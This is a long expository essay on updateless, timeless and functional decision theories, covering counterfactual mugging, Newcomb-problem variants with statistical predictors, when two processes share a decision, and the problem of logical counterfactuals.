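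Here E₁ is a history of the first program, E₂ a history of the second, and so on. P_Y is the probability the agent assigns to a combination of histories if S returns Y on input X.

The agent never uses the fact that it received X to rule out a program. It can ignore any program that neither calls S with input X nor otherwise depends on S's output for X, because that program runs the same way whatever S returns for X.

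Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. (He has Omega ask for money on heads, but the labels make no difference.) An agent that would pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse ends with $100 either way. The difference is the $4,950 that Nesov calculated. At these stakes, paying is worthwhile even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

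An agent that never updates can still use what it observes. Dai gives the example of an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time. Before each draw, the agent receives the list of earlier draws as input and states a probability that the next ball will be red, scoring points for accuracy. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An ordinary Bayesian would reach the same probabilities by updating.

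Updating and not updating recommend different acts only when the agent's output on one input affects the results of runs in which it receives another. The urn example has no such connection, since the agent's prediction after a red ball doesn't affect its score in runs that began with a white one. Counterfactual mugging has one, because what the agent would do on tails determines what it receives on heads.

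Dai left two large problems open. The agent relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what follows from each output, and he had no account of how it should work. He also didn't know how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

Dai remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to have specified a "causal" timeless theory, while his own could be described as an "evidential" TDT. Dai's agent compares whole strategies. To evaluate a strategy T, it provisionally takes as an axiom that S is logically equivalent to T, then recalculates everything it is unsure of. Dai thought this was simpler than surgery on a graph and asked what advantage the surgery had. One possible advantage appears in Drescher's example of numbered acts, where an agent that took "I choose act 6" as an axiom could again overvalue that act, and surgery prevents this. Yudkowsky and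 Soares note that some functional decision theorists still hope for an evidential version, but they had no definition of probabilities conditional on a false logical sentence.

The five theories give these verdicts:

| | CDT and EDT | TDT | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, safe in the city | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take box B only | Take box B only |
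| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse by the formula, against its author's wishes | Pay |

### Choosing policies instead of acts

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent who chooses policies can always adopt the policy of doing whatever seems best after updating, but an agent who updates first can't always do what the best policy requires. They conclude that the policy-chooser does better whenever the two methods differ. But they are comparing average results calculated before the observation, and someone who has already seen tails may reply that she no longer cares about the average.

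Their main example is an artificial agent that trades stocks. A researcher has its source code and can predict it perfectly. She builds a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, since $100 million is the smaller loss. If the agent's policy is to refuse, she never releases the virus.

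A causal agent who chose policies would get this right, but it would fail in a second version, where the researcher makes her prediction from a copy of the agent's *original* code and the agent can then modify itself before she decides. The causal agent treats that copy's behaviour as independent of its own, so it sees no point in committing to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein therefore think choosing policies is enough only if the agent also treats its choice as the logical output of its algorithm, as TDT already did.

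The idea of choosing policies is older than UDT. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated choosing a policy for all situations at once. They also cite a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that applied the idea to an infinite decision problem, and a 2010 proposal by Christopher Meacham that resembles Dai's.

### Should she pay after the coin has landed?

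Yudkowsky and Soares defend taking one transparent box with arguments that also apply to the mugging. Causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to take one box if they had advance notice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. They also appeal to the principle that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An evidential agent violates this principle because she would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B. She would take one box if blindfolded, so the predictor would fill it. Similarly, an updating agent who knew about Omega's game in advance would prefer not to learn how the coin landed.

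Not everyone agrees that an agent should act as though she had bound herself in advance just because she would have wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce think it can be rational to want one thing in advance and do another when the time comes. On that view, the agent should have signed a contract if she could, but since she didn't, she should keep her $100. The objection becomes harder to dismiss as the stakes rise. At the extreme, in the Bomb case, the best policy has the agent take a box that she can see contains a live bomb.

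A comment under Nesov's post makes paying seem more ordinary. Only two tickets remain in a $10,000 lottery. While you are out, your friend Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Most people would pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Another commenter replied that you have a long friendship with Bob to protect and want him to do such favours again, and neither is true of Omega. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that most people agree to pay when Omega regularly makes such offers. This suggests that much of the intuition for paying comes from expecting to play again.

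Some people try to justify paying without giving up updating. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, she can't be sure she is real. If she is the simulation, paying wins $10,000 for her original, and if she is real, it costs her $100. So if she cares about the original's money as much as her own, she should pay when her probability of being the simulation is more than 1/101. Soares and Fallenstein similarly describe their policy-chooser as acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was real or only part of someone's prediction.

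But this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, offers only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations of the agent when the coin lands heads. The policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But an agent who counts herself among three equally likely instances, two of them simulated, values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. She therefore pays, a mistake that an updateless agent avoids.

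A symmetrical version of the game gives a cleaner argument for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other side. An agent who pays on both sides gains $9,900 however the coin lands, while one who refuses on both sides gets nothing, so the case for paying doesn't depend on accepting a loss in one outcome for a better average. But an updating agent might also pay if she realises that she will reason the same way on both sides, in which case the game doesn't show that she has to stop updating.

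### Which prior?

An updateless agent has to evaluate policies using some set of probabilities, and it isn't obvious which. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, asks where the 0.5 in the advance calculation comes from. The agent knows the coin was fair only because Omega told her after it had landed. If she uses the probabilities she had before that conversation, she has no reason to expect an offer from Omega.

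A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* turned this into an objection by inventing "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and one of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Someone replied that once Omega is standing in front of her, No-mega is no longer a serious possibility, but an updateless agent isn't supposed to make that update. A better reply is that she has more reason, even beforehand, to expect Omega alone than Omega with No-mega secretly watching. This may well be true, but her choice then depends on how likely she once thought she was to meet various strange beings.

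FDT has the same difficulty in another form. Its equation separates the agent's probability distribution P from her observation x, and x is the only thing she doesn't update on. If she had learned the result of the toss earlier, so that it was already part of P, then according to the equation she should refuse. So FDT's recommendation depends on where one decides the problem begins.

The problem is harder if Omega uses a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each value a probability of one half, and the policy of paying looks as good as before. If she calculates it and finds that she lost, she knows the winning value was never possible. To pay anyway, she has to set aside arithmetic as well as an observation. Dai's proposal doesn't specify how much arithmetic her starting point should include.

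*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* raises the more practical concern that even a predictor who has an agent's source code is unlikely to know exactly what she has observed, because her observations contain random noise. Problems like these may therefore be rare, and other considerations may matter more in choosing the best decision algorithm for a real agent. One response in the discussion is that an agent can commit to a policy very early in her reasoning. Even a predictor with little computing power could then tell what she will do without reproducing the rest of her thoughts.

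## When do two physical processes count as running the same decision?

A predictor who doesn't know exactly what an agent has seen can't run her exact computation. Whether this matters depends on what TDT and FDT count as running the same decision. The agent has to know which parts of the world depend on her logical node. If she leaves out her twin's decision, she will defect against her twin, and if she wrongly includes a gene, she will refuse the protective gum in the hope of not having that gene.

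### From exact copies to good guessers

An exact copy in an identical setting is the easy case. Both agents start in the same state and receive the same inputs, so they run the same computation and, unless something malfunctions, make the same choice.

In his 2010 report, Yudkowsky gradually departs from this case. In one variation, he puts the copies in rooms of different colours. Strictly speaking, the copies now run different computations, because the colour is an input. But if the colour doesn't affect the choice, anyone who understands their reasoning can tell that they will choose alike without yet knowing what they will choose. A single node can then represent the part of the reasoning that determines the choice. If one copy finds red walls unsettling, or uses the colour to break ties, the copies need separate nodes.

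Two processes can also compute the same result by different methods. One machine might add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. Their steps are very different, but we can prove that their answers agree for every n. In the same way, a predictor might prove what an agent will decide without going through her deliberation, and its forecast would still belong on her node.

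The hardest case is a predictor that is only probably right, with a rough model of the agent and no proof that the model matches her. There are two computations, each with its own fixed output. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's node to the prediction and calls this somewhat ad hoc. His argument about the two calculators doesn't justify the arrow, because the calculators ran a single computation in two places. For two computations, the Markov condition implies only that the outputs need some connection. An arrow from agent to predictor seems reasonable, since the predictor is trying to match her. But if she is also trying to work out what the predictor will conclude, a second arrow would have to point back to her, and causal graphs don't allow loops.

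Even a very weak connection can affect her choice. Suppose the prediction follows her reasoning with probability m. Otherwise, the predictor fills box B with probability r, regardless of her decision.

- One box: $1,000,000 × (m + (1 − m)r)
- Two boxes: $1,000,000 × (1 − m)r + $1,000

With these payoffs, taking one box is better whenever m is above 0.1%, so an FDT agent should take one box even if there is only a small chance that the predictor has a good model of her.

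### Provable equivalence and its limit

Yudkowsky's rule is that two statements may share a node if each provably implies the other. This covers Gauss's shortcut, but taken literally it covers far too much. If A and B are both theorems, then "if A then B" is a theorem because B is, and "if B then A" is a theorem because A is. Any two theorems are therefore equivalent, so the rule would let "678 × 987 is 669186" share a node with "there are infinitely many primes".

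This would lead an agent to make bad choices. Suppose she plays the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used for the twins, against a machine that always cooperates. She should defect and collect $1,001,000. But suppose she has proved that her own computation outputs "cooperate". That statement and "the machine outputs cooperate" are both theorems, so the literal rule puts them on one node. When she supposes that she defects, she must suppose that the machine defects too. She therefore compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates, which earns her $1,000 less than defecting would have.

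The rule has to be limited to equivalences that the agent can establish before she knows the answers. We can prove that Gauss's shortcut is correct without doing the addition, and we can see that the copy in the red room will match the copy in the green room without knowing what either will do. But we can show that the agent matches the machine only by finding out what each does and seeing that the results coincide.

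Even with this limit, the rule is imprecise. For a short calculation, it may be quicker to work out both answers than to prove that they must agree, so what someone knows before working them out depends on the order in which she thinks. Two people who know different theorems could then draw different graphs of the same situation. This is acceptable if a logical node represents the reasoner's own uncertainty, as Yudkowsky holds, but it is harder to accept in FDT if subjunctive dependence is supposed to hold between physical systems and functions regardless of what anyone knows.

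We could instead require two processes to agree over a whole range of inputs. Gauss's shortcut passes this test, and the machine that always cooperates fails it, because the agent doesn't always cooperate. But a predictor built only for Newcomb's problem would also fail, because it matches the agent in only one situation, and the theories need to count that predictor as running the same decision.

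### How many agents share the node?

On a strict reading, FDT's equation gives two agents a shared node only if they have identical beliefs and observations. This excludes nearly all pairs of agents, including an agent and its copy in another room.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on the FDT paper that was later put online, reads the theory much more broadly. On this reading, when an agent supposes that FDT recommends a certain act in her problem, she supposes it for every FDT agent in history who has faced that problem. In the referee's example, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So FDT tells him to have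 children, while a causal agent in his position would have a much better life.

A strict reader of FDT can avoid this by pointing out that father and son are unlikely to have had the same beliefs and observations. But by that standard, most people who are supposed to cooperate because they think alike probably wouldn't count as running the same decision either.

The referee suggests a more modest supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Unlike the supposition that a fixed function has a different output, this one could be true. It also concerns only the agent, so it needn't change what the father did. It should still cover a predictor who has studied her, but it is less clear that it covers a twin in another room, whose choice is connected to hers only because they reason alike.

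The referee also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer in one problem can hold its answers to other problems fixed. If she can't, she may end up choosing an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. The coloured rooms show why this is hard to settle. With two separate nodes, she can suppose that she cooperates in the green room and defects in the red one. But she knows that colour makes no difference to her, so it would be odd to change only one answer.

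### MacAskill's calculators

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about which function a device computes. The philosopher William MacAskill denies this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a post on LessWrong. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there write negative numbers without a minus sign and positive numbers with one, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

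MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines determines which description is right, because whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their outputs. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her. FDT would then imply that she should take one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another, with no fact to decide between them.

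A defender of FDT can reply that the graph doesn't have to settle the question. If both calculators multiply 678 by 987, ours shows 669186 and the foreign one shows −669186. On either interpretation, anyone who learns one display can work out the other. A single node for the product, with an arrow to each display, gives the right probabilities as long as the rule for the foreign display adds the minus sign. A predictor could likewise write "2" in its notes to mean one box, and what it puts in box B would still depend on the agent's reasoning.

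This answers the example well, but MacAskill's point is more general. With a long enough codebook, we could interpret the changing states of a rock as the steps of someone's deliberation, and the rock would then seem to share her node. The limit on provable equivalence helps here too. To write the rock's codebook, we would already have to know what she decides, so we can't learn anything about her decision from the rock. The foreign calculator's codebook, by contrast, is one line long, and we can write it before doing any multiplication.

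That reply separates the clear cases, but it gives up the idea that physics alone determines which systems share a function. Sharing a function then depends on whether a reasoner can connect two systems by a simple rule without first working out the answer. Both "simple" and "first" allow borderline cases, so MacAskill seems to be right that no sharp physical fact settles which systems share a function. Defenders of FDT can accept this if ordinary predictors and twins are far from borderline.

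### Predictors that use a correlate

Suppose a predictor tests the agent for a gene that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack, then fills box B if it finds the gene. It might be as accurate as a predictor that simulates her, even though it doesn't model her reasoning at all. But FDT treats this case like the chewing-gum problem. No arrow runs from her logical node to her genes, so she takes both boxes.

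A puzzle by Weiner (2004), which Yudkowsky describes at the start of his report, has a similar structure without any predictor. Your friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some people are robots without knowing it, and robots have rockets in their heels that fire only when needed for a rescue. In past cases, every robot jumped in, and almost no humans did. Jumping would therefore be strong evidence that you have rockets. But whether you were given rockets did not depend on how you would reason today, so an FDT agent should jump only if she already has enough reason to think she is a robot.

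MacAskill objects that the line between a correlate and a prediction is arbitrary. In one of his examples, a condition like the smoking lesion inclines people to one-box and also causes money to appear in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If a person instead checks for the condition and puts the money in by hand, this looks like a prediction, so FDT would presumably switch to one-boxing, although the extra person seems irrelevant. He also describes a series of cases in which the process gradually becomes more like an agent making predictions. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

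The first half of this objection seems to misapply the theory. Someone who only checks for the condition is not modelling anyone's reasoning, so FDT can recommend taking both boxes whether or not he is there. The probability m from the earlier calculation partly answers the problem of the series. If m rises gradually, the advice changes at 0.1%, where the two options have equal expected value, so a small error there loses very little expected value. All theories that compare expected utilities have such crossing points. However, the calculation assumes we can say how likely a process is to follow the agent's reasoning, which is hard when the process only partly resembles a model of her.

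### A predictor made of ordinary statistics

Most versions of Newcomb's problem leave the predictor's method vague. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a predictor that someone with enough money and few scruples could build today. Before each participant chooses, it sorts her into a category using ordinary facts, such as whether she was born in North America, whether she has taken a philosophy course, her height and her brain volume. It then predicts her choice from how often people in her category take one box.

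To find these rates, the predictor first needs to watch people make the choice. It recruits people from each category and uses faked evidence to convince them that they are facing a predictor of a certain accuracy. If their choices don't allow that accuracy, it tries again with a lower figure. Once the claimed accuracy matches what their choices allow, it can run the real experiment and tell participants the truth about its record. It also randomises some predictions so that it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

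In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a first category, in which 5% take one box. The rest belong to a second, in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for 13.9% of the first category and for everyone in the second, which makes it right about 77% of the time for both kinds of participant. That is far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree. His figures imply these average winnings:

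| | Take box B only | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall, yet within each category they are $1,000 poorer. The chewing-gum study had the same pattern.

The problem is a Newcomb problem only if participants don't know too much. Someone who knew her category and how often the predictor fills the box for it would learn nothing more about the box's contents from her own choice, so even an evidential agent would take both boxes. Neal therefore suggests categories that people can't easily identify in themselves, such as brain volume or gene variants. Private knowledge is a greater threat, because a participant may think she is unlike the rest of her category. Neal concedes that no one can be sure the conditions would hold in practice,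 but he thinks it is enough that we can easily imagine them holding.

### Neal's four problems

Neal argues for taking both boxes by moving in steps from a case in which nearly everyone accepts the causal answer.

1. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Nearly everyone agrees that one should smoke.
2. The lesion affects people's *decision rule* instead. Everyone has the same beliefs and wants to smoke, but people with the lesion tend to reason in a way that leads them to do it. There is no telltale urge, so the tickle defence doesn't apply.
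3. In an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor fills everyone's box if most people in the population would take one box, and no one's box otherwise.
4. In the standard problem, the predictor uses categories.

In the second problem, an evidential agent would pay a small sum to learn whether she had the lesion, and would then smoke whatever the result. Neal finds this clearly irrational. In the third, participants learn that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, where R might be 80%. A participant who thinks she is typical will treat her own choice as evidence of what the majority does. But since everyone's box has the same contents, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the argument that one-boxers end up richer doesn't apply.

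For the fourth problem, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. The predictor might use church lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if a participant knew exactly how any of these was connected to her choice, she would see that she should take both boxes. He concludes that, since this is true of every possible connection, she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know which connection exists. The evidential theorist Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. He holds that learning the connection changes the problem, because the agent's act is then no longer a sign of what is in the box.

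Neal thinks that FDT gives the same answers as CDT in the two smoking problems, since no other use of the agent's decision function matters to her there. He sees trouble for FDT in the other two problems, whether it recommends one box or both. It may recommend both, because the predictor has no model of the participant. In that case, he writes, "a major argument for FDT is lost", because the taunt that two-boxers end up poor applies to FDT agents as well. Or it may recommend one box, because the people in the predictor's sample also had decision functions, and the participant can imagine their choices changing with hers. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and leaves open which choice FDT recommends.

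### What a defender of FDT could answer

The simplest answer is to accept that FDT recommends taking both boxes and deny that this counts against the theory. According to the referee's report, Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in dilemmas where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour. In Neal's problem the outcome also depends on her category, which she can't choose. As the table shows, a two-boxer does better than a one-boxer from the same category. This answer is consistent, but it narrows FDT's appeal, because an agent who knows only that a predictor is 77% accurate can't tell what FDT recommends. She also needs to know how the predictor makes its predictions.

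The other answer is that some people in the sample may share the agent's node. This is less extravagant than Neal suggests, because FDT already supposes that a twin's choice changes with the agent's. The people in the sample also believed that they were in a real Newcomb problem, so they had much the same evidence as she does. Her choice matters only if enough of them reason as she does. In the impersonal problem, suppose a share f of the population runs her decision function. If 80% of people take one box and she is one of them, then supposing that her function outputs two-boxing lowers the figure to 80% − f. The predictor leaves the boxes empty only if this figure is below 50%, so f must be more than 30%. In general, if a share R of people take one box, her output makes a difference only if f is greater than R − 50%.

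FDT would therefore probably recommend taking both boxes to an unusual reasoner in a mixed population, and one box to someone whose way of thinking is common. This treats the figure she was given for R as fixed, but her function's output could also have affected it, and it isn't clear how an FDT agent should allow for that. As with Hofstadter's letter, the agent has to estimate how many others share her computation.

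Neal also thinks that a predictor could reach 99.99% accuracy with human participants only by simulating their thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious. The participant then can't be sure she is real, as in the simulation argument for paying in counterfactual mugging. Even a causal agent who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and who cares about the real person's winnings either way, expects to gain $499,500 more by taking one box than by taking both. FDT would then be unnecessary. Neal allows that some models may be too good to count as statistics but not good enough to be conscious.

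Neal also uses simulations to question whether the real and simulated participants should count as one decision-maker. If the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, the best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. The simulated and real participants can then act differently, so he concludes that they aren't a single person who must always make the same choice. But FDT treats random numbers as observations, so all four participants can run the same function and still act differently.

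A predictor might use a shortcut like Gauss's and prove what an agent will do, without creating anyone the agent might be. Neal's argument doesn't cover this case. The agent can be sure that she is real, so she takes both boxes if she follows causal decision theory. An FDT agent takes one, because the proof is about her decision function. Neal would doubt that anyone could prove this about a human being, whose choice might depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. Such a proof is easier to imagine for a short computer program, but he sets artificial participants aside because the standard problem is about people.

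## What does it mean to suppose that a fixed computation gave a different output?

Suppose a predictor has proved that a short computer program will take only box B. To choose as TDT and FDT require, the program must still consider what would happen if it output "two boxes". But its code and inputs are fixed, so that output is impossible, just as it is impossible for 678 × 987 to equal 669168 instead of 669186.

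A fixed computation has exactly one output, and it has that output necessarily. An agent that follows either theory evaluates each option by supposing that its decision computation outputs that option. If it compares five options, one of these suppositions is therefore true and the other four are logically impossible. A conditional whose "if" part is impossible is called a *counterpossible*. The counterpossibles that matter here are *logical counterfactuals*, claims about what would be true if a computation had a different output.

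CDT mostly avoids the problem because its counterfactuals are about physical acts. "If she had braked, she would have missed the dog" describes something that could have happened. TDT and FDT use counterfactuals about the output of a fixed computation, which no chance event could have changed.

### Ignorance as a defence

As early as 2009, Yudkowsky conceded that TDT was a fragment of a solution and that it assumed a module for reasoning about impossible possible worlds. He called the module "magic" to remind himself that he didn't understand how it would work.

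Yudkowsky's defence is that the agent, like the observer of the two calculators, doesn't yet know which of her suppositions are impossible. Mathematicians often reason from the same position. In the 1980s, they proved that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's last theorem, and they regarded this as a major discovery even though nobody yet knew whether the conjecture was true. Nobody would publish a proof that Fermat's last theorem follows from 2 = 1, although in standard logic it does. Yudkowsky concludes that people already reason selectively about what would follow from a mathematical claim, and that TDT requires only this kind of reasoning.

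This shows that such reasoning is possible but doesn't explain how it works. Yudkowsky himself also noticed that supposing an output differs from learning one. If an agent saw a copy of her decision procedure return act 6, she could infer that act 6 was the best. But when she merely supposes that her procedure returns act 6, she must not infer this, or she will overvalue the act, as in Drescher's example. She should still infer that other copies would return act 6.

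Yudkowsky saw two ways to allow only the inference about the copies. One was to let the agent draw conclusions about other physical systems but not about her own comparison of the options. The other was to give logical facts something like a causal order, in which "act 6 is best" is a parent of "the output is act 6", so that surgery on the output would leave the ranking of the acts unchanged. He left both as suggestions.

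### When the agent can foresee her choice

An agent can't appeal to ignorance once she knows what she will do. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona, who follows FDT, can work out that she will take one box long before she reaches for it. From then on, she knows that the output "two boxes" is impossible.

In the comments on his February 2010 post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher points out that an agent who may still revise her intention doesn't really know her choice, because the intention is poor evidence of what she will do. This helps an agent who is still wavering, but not Fiona, who has no reason to revise anything.

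In 2009, Yudkowsky gave another answer, which was that an agent who knows an option isn't her output also knows it isn't the best one, so she can stop considering it. This is harmless if she knows it because she has already compared the options. But suppose she hasn't started thinking when a trusted friend tells her that she will take both boxes. If she drops one-boxing for that reason, she takes both, the friend turns out to be right, and she leaves with $1,000. To avoid this, she has to keep evaluating options she believes she won't take.

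FDT lets Fiona evaluate options she is certain she won't take. She still calculates $11,000 for taking both boxes, though she knows the world that figure describes is impossible. The figure's meaning therefore can't come from her ignorance of what she will choose. It would also be strange if it did, because an agent who reasoned faster would then have fewer options she could sensibly consider.

### Why the usual reading of "if" doesn't help

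On the standard account of counterfactuals, which Stalnaker and Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds. If A is impossible, it holds in no possible world, so there is no case in which A holds and C fails. Every conditional of this kind, called a counterpossible, therefore counts as trivially true, whatever C is.

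On this account, if an agent in Newcomb's problem faces a perfect predictor and her computation in fact outputs "one box", it is true that if the output were "two boxes", she would get $1,000. The same conditional is also true with $1,001,000, $1,000,000, or $0 as the payoff. TDT's formula weights each payoff by the probability of its conditional, and all four conditionals have probability 1. The formula therefore assigns two-boxing the sum of the four payoffs, $2,002,000, which is more than the $1,000,000 for one-boxing.

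So the formula recommends two boxes. But if her computation did output "two boxes", then "one box" would be the impossible output and would get the score of $2,002,000 instead. Whichever option the computation outputs, the other gets a higher score, so on this reading no computation could satisfy the formula.

A commenter under Drescher's post observes that in formal logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so if we reverse one mathematical fact and keep the rest, we can derive anything. The commenter adds that we might instead get a different system of mathematics, but we would then need to know how that system related to the physical world.

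Some conditionals in mathematics only look like counterpossibles. Logicians discuss what people could compute if they had an effective method for an unsolvable problem. Burgess (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, describes how he first thought a colleague was supposing that mathematical truths were false. He then realised that the colleague was denying only the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a simple idealised computer can carry out any effective procedure. The thesis connects an informal idea to a formal one and isn't a theorem, so someone can deny it without contradicting mathematics. An agent who supposes that her decision function gave a different output can't reinterpret her supposition in this way, because what a function returns on a given input is a mathematical fact.

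### Impossible worlds

Some philosophers respond by adding *impossible worlds*, in which logically impossible things are true. On this view, a counterpossible is true if its "then" part holds in the most similar world, possible or not, in which its "if" part holds. We can then say that if the computation had output "two boxes", the agent would have got $1,000 and not $1,001,000.

However, someone still has to specify what these worlds contain. They can't contain every logical consequence of what is true in them, or everything would be true in all of them. Someone must also decide which are most similar to ours. For an agent who actually takes one box, there are at least two candidates:

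- Her function returns "two boxes" wherever anything computes it. The predictor's model of her therefore also returned "two boxes", and box B is empty.
- Her own run of the function returns "two boxes", but the predictor's model returned "one box", and box B is full.

FDT requires the world with the empty box to count as more similar. That world preserves the rule that a computation has the same output everywhere, but its past is different. A two-boxer can instead rank the world with the full box as more similar, because its past is unchanged. Lewis's own standards of similarity for ordinary counterfactuals also favour keeping the past largely fixed. Yudkowsky would object that the full-box world is visibly inconsistent. That is a reason to rank it lower, but one that has to be argued for. Impossible worlds let one-boxers and two-boxers state their disagreement but don't settle it.

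### Supposing a different function

An agent could try to avoid the impossibility by supposing that she ran a different function. This supposition is consistent, because people might have had different brains and computers might have had different programs.

Yudkowsky and Soares's agent asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" They reject the question of what would happen if she reached her decisions by another process.

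The alternative works in some cases. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that evaluates its options by setting a node for its own "innards". In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has scanned those innards, so supposing they were different changes what is in box B, and the agent takes one box.

But a twin in another room has her own internal workings. If I suppose that I ran a different function, I have no reason to suppose that my twin did too, so I should defect. I could suppose that we both ran a different function, but my only reason for changing hers along with mine is that we run the same one. I would then be relying on the connection that the new question was meant to replace.

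It is also unclear which other function the agent should imagine. Many functions return "two boxes" in Newcomb's problem but differ in what they return elsewhere. These differences matter if someone rewards agents for following a particular function. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that always picks the act that comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards exactly the agents who follow it. An agent who imagined following this rule would count the reward as a benefit of the act, although she would earn nothing by performing the same act for another reason. Comparing functions may be a good way to decide what sort of agent to build, but it isn't a way for an existing agent to decide which output to give.

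### The missing operator and the supplied graph

If the agent has to suppose that this very function returned something else, the theory needs to say what else would then be true. This would be the job of the "true" operator that Yudkowsky and Soares want but can't define. With it, the FDT equation would need no graph:

FDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a))

Applying the operator to the sentence "this function returns 'two boxes'" should make it likely that box B is empty, without changing the agent's chance of having a cancer-causing lesion or the arithmetic she uses to add up her money. Ordinary conditioning can't do this. If she gives the sentence probability zero, the conditional probabilities are undefined. If she gives it some small probability, conditioning treats the sentence as evidence, so she may conclude that taking both boxes must have been the better option.

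A general operator for evaluating mathematical counterfactuals would make most of the rest of TDT unnecessary. Drescher asked why an agent who had one would use it only to find out which nodes depend on her decision, when she could simply ask whether taking one box would lead to $1,000,000. Dai replied that this was basically the approach he had taken in UDT. UDT leaves the evaluation to a subroutine, which Dai couldn't specify either.

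The published version of FDT takes the graph G as an input. This makes the calculation well defined, but the graph now determines everything the operator was supposed to work out. If Fiona's graph has her logical node leading to her act but not to the prediction, the FDT equation makes her take both boxes, for the same reason as Carl, who follows CDT. If the graph has an arrow from her node to the lesion, she may refuse to smoke. One-boxers and two-boxers could accept the same equation and continue their old disagreement by arguing about which graph to put into it.

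Drescher had raised much the same worry about UDT, which describes the world with a program instead of a graph. In Dai's program for the transparent boxes, the agent and the predictor both use the algorithm S. Drescher wrote a second program in which the predictor uses S1, a fixed stand-in that happens to give the same answer as S. The two programs have the same physical structure and give the same payoff for whatever S actually returns. They differ only in that if S returned something else, the prediction would also change in Dai's program but not in Drescher's. Under Drescher's program, the agent should therefore take both boxes.

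Drescher thought Dai's program was correct, but he wanted the theory to explain why. A commenter replied that if two programs fit the story and disagree, the problem must be underspecified. Drescher answered that the physical description was complete, and that working out the counterfactual consequences is the main job of a decision theory. He seems to be right, since one-boxers and two-boxers agree about all the physical facts of Newcomb's problem.

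### Which way does the arrow point?

The choice of graph can reverse the advice even when two graphs agree about every probability. Here is a toy case, constructed for illustration. An agent must output A or B. Act A costs her $1, and B is free. She receives $100 if a certain distant digit of π is even. She has not calculated the digit, but she knows that it correlates with her output:

| | Digit even | Digit odd |
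|---|---|---|
| Output A | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Output B | 0.5% | 49.5% |

Outputs A and B are equally likely, and so are even and odd digits. The output matches the digit's parity 99% of the time, where A matches even and B matches odd.

If the digit is upstream, the arrow runs from the digit to the output. The agent cuts that arrow when she sets her output, so the digit keeps its 50% chance of being even.

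- A: 0.5 × $100 − $1 = $49
- B: 0.5 × $100 = $50

Now suppose the output is upstream. The digit is then downstream of what she sets, and she recomputes it.

- A: 0.99 × $100 − $1 = $98
- B: 0.01 × $100 = $1

She should choose B on the first graph and A on the second. Both graphs reproduce the table exactly, so she cannot work out which one to use from information about the correlation alone.

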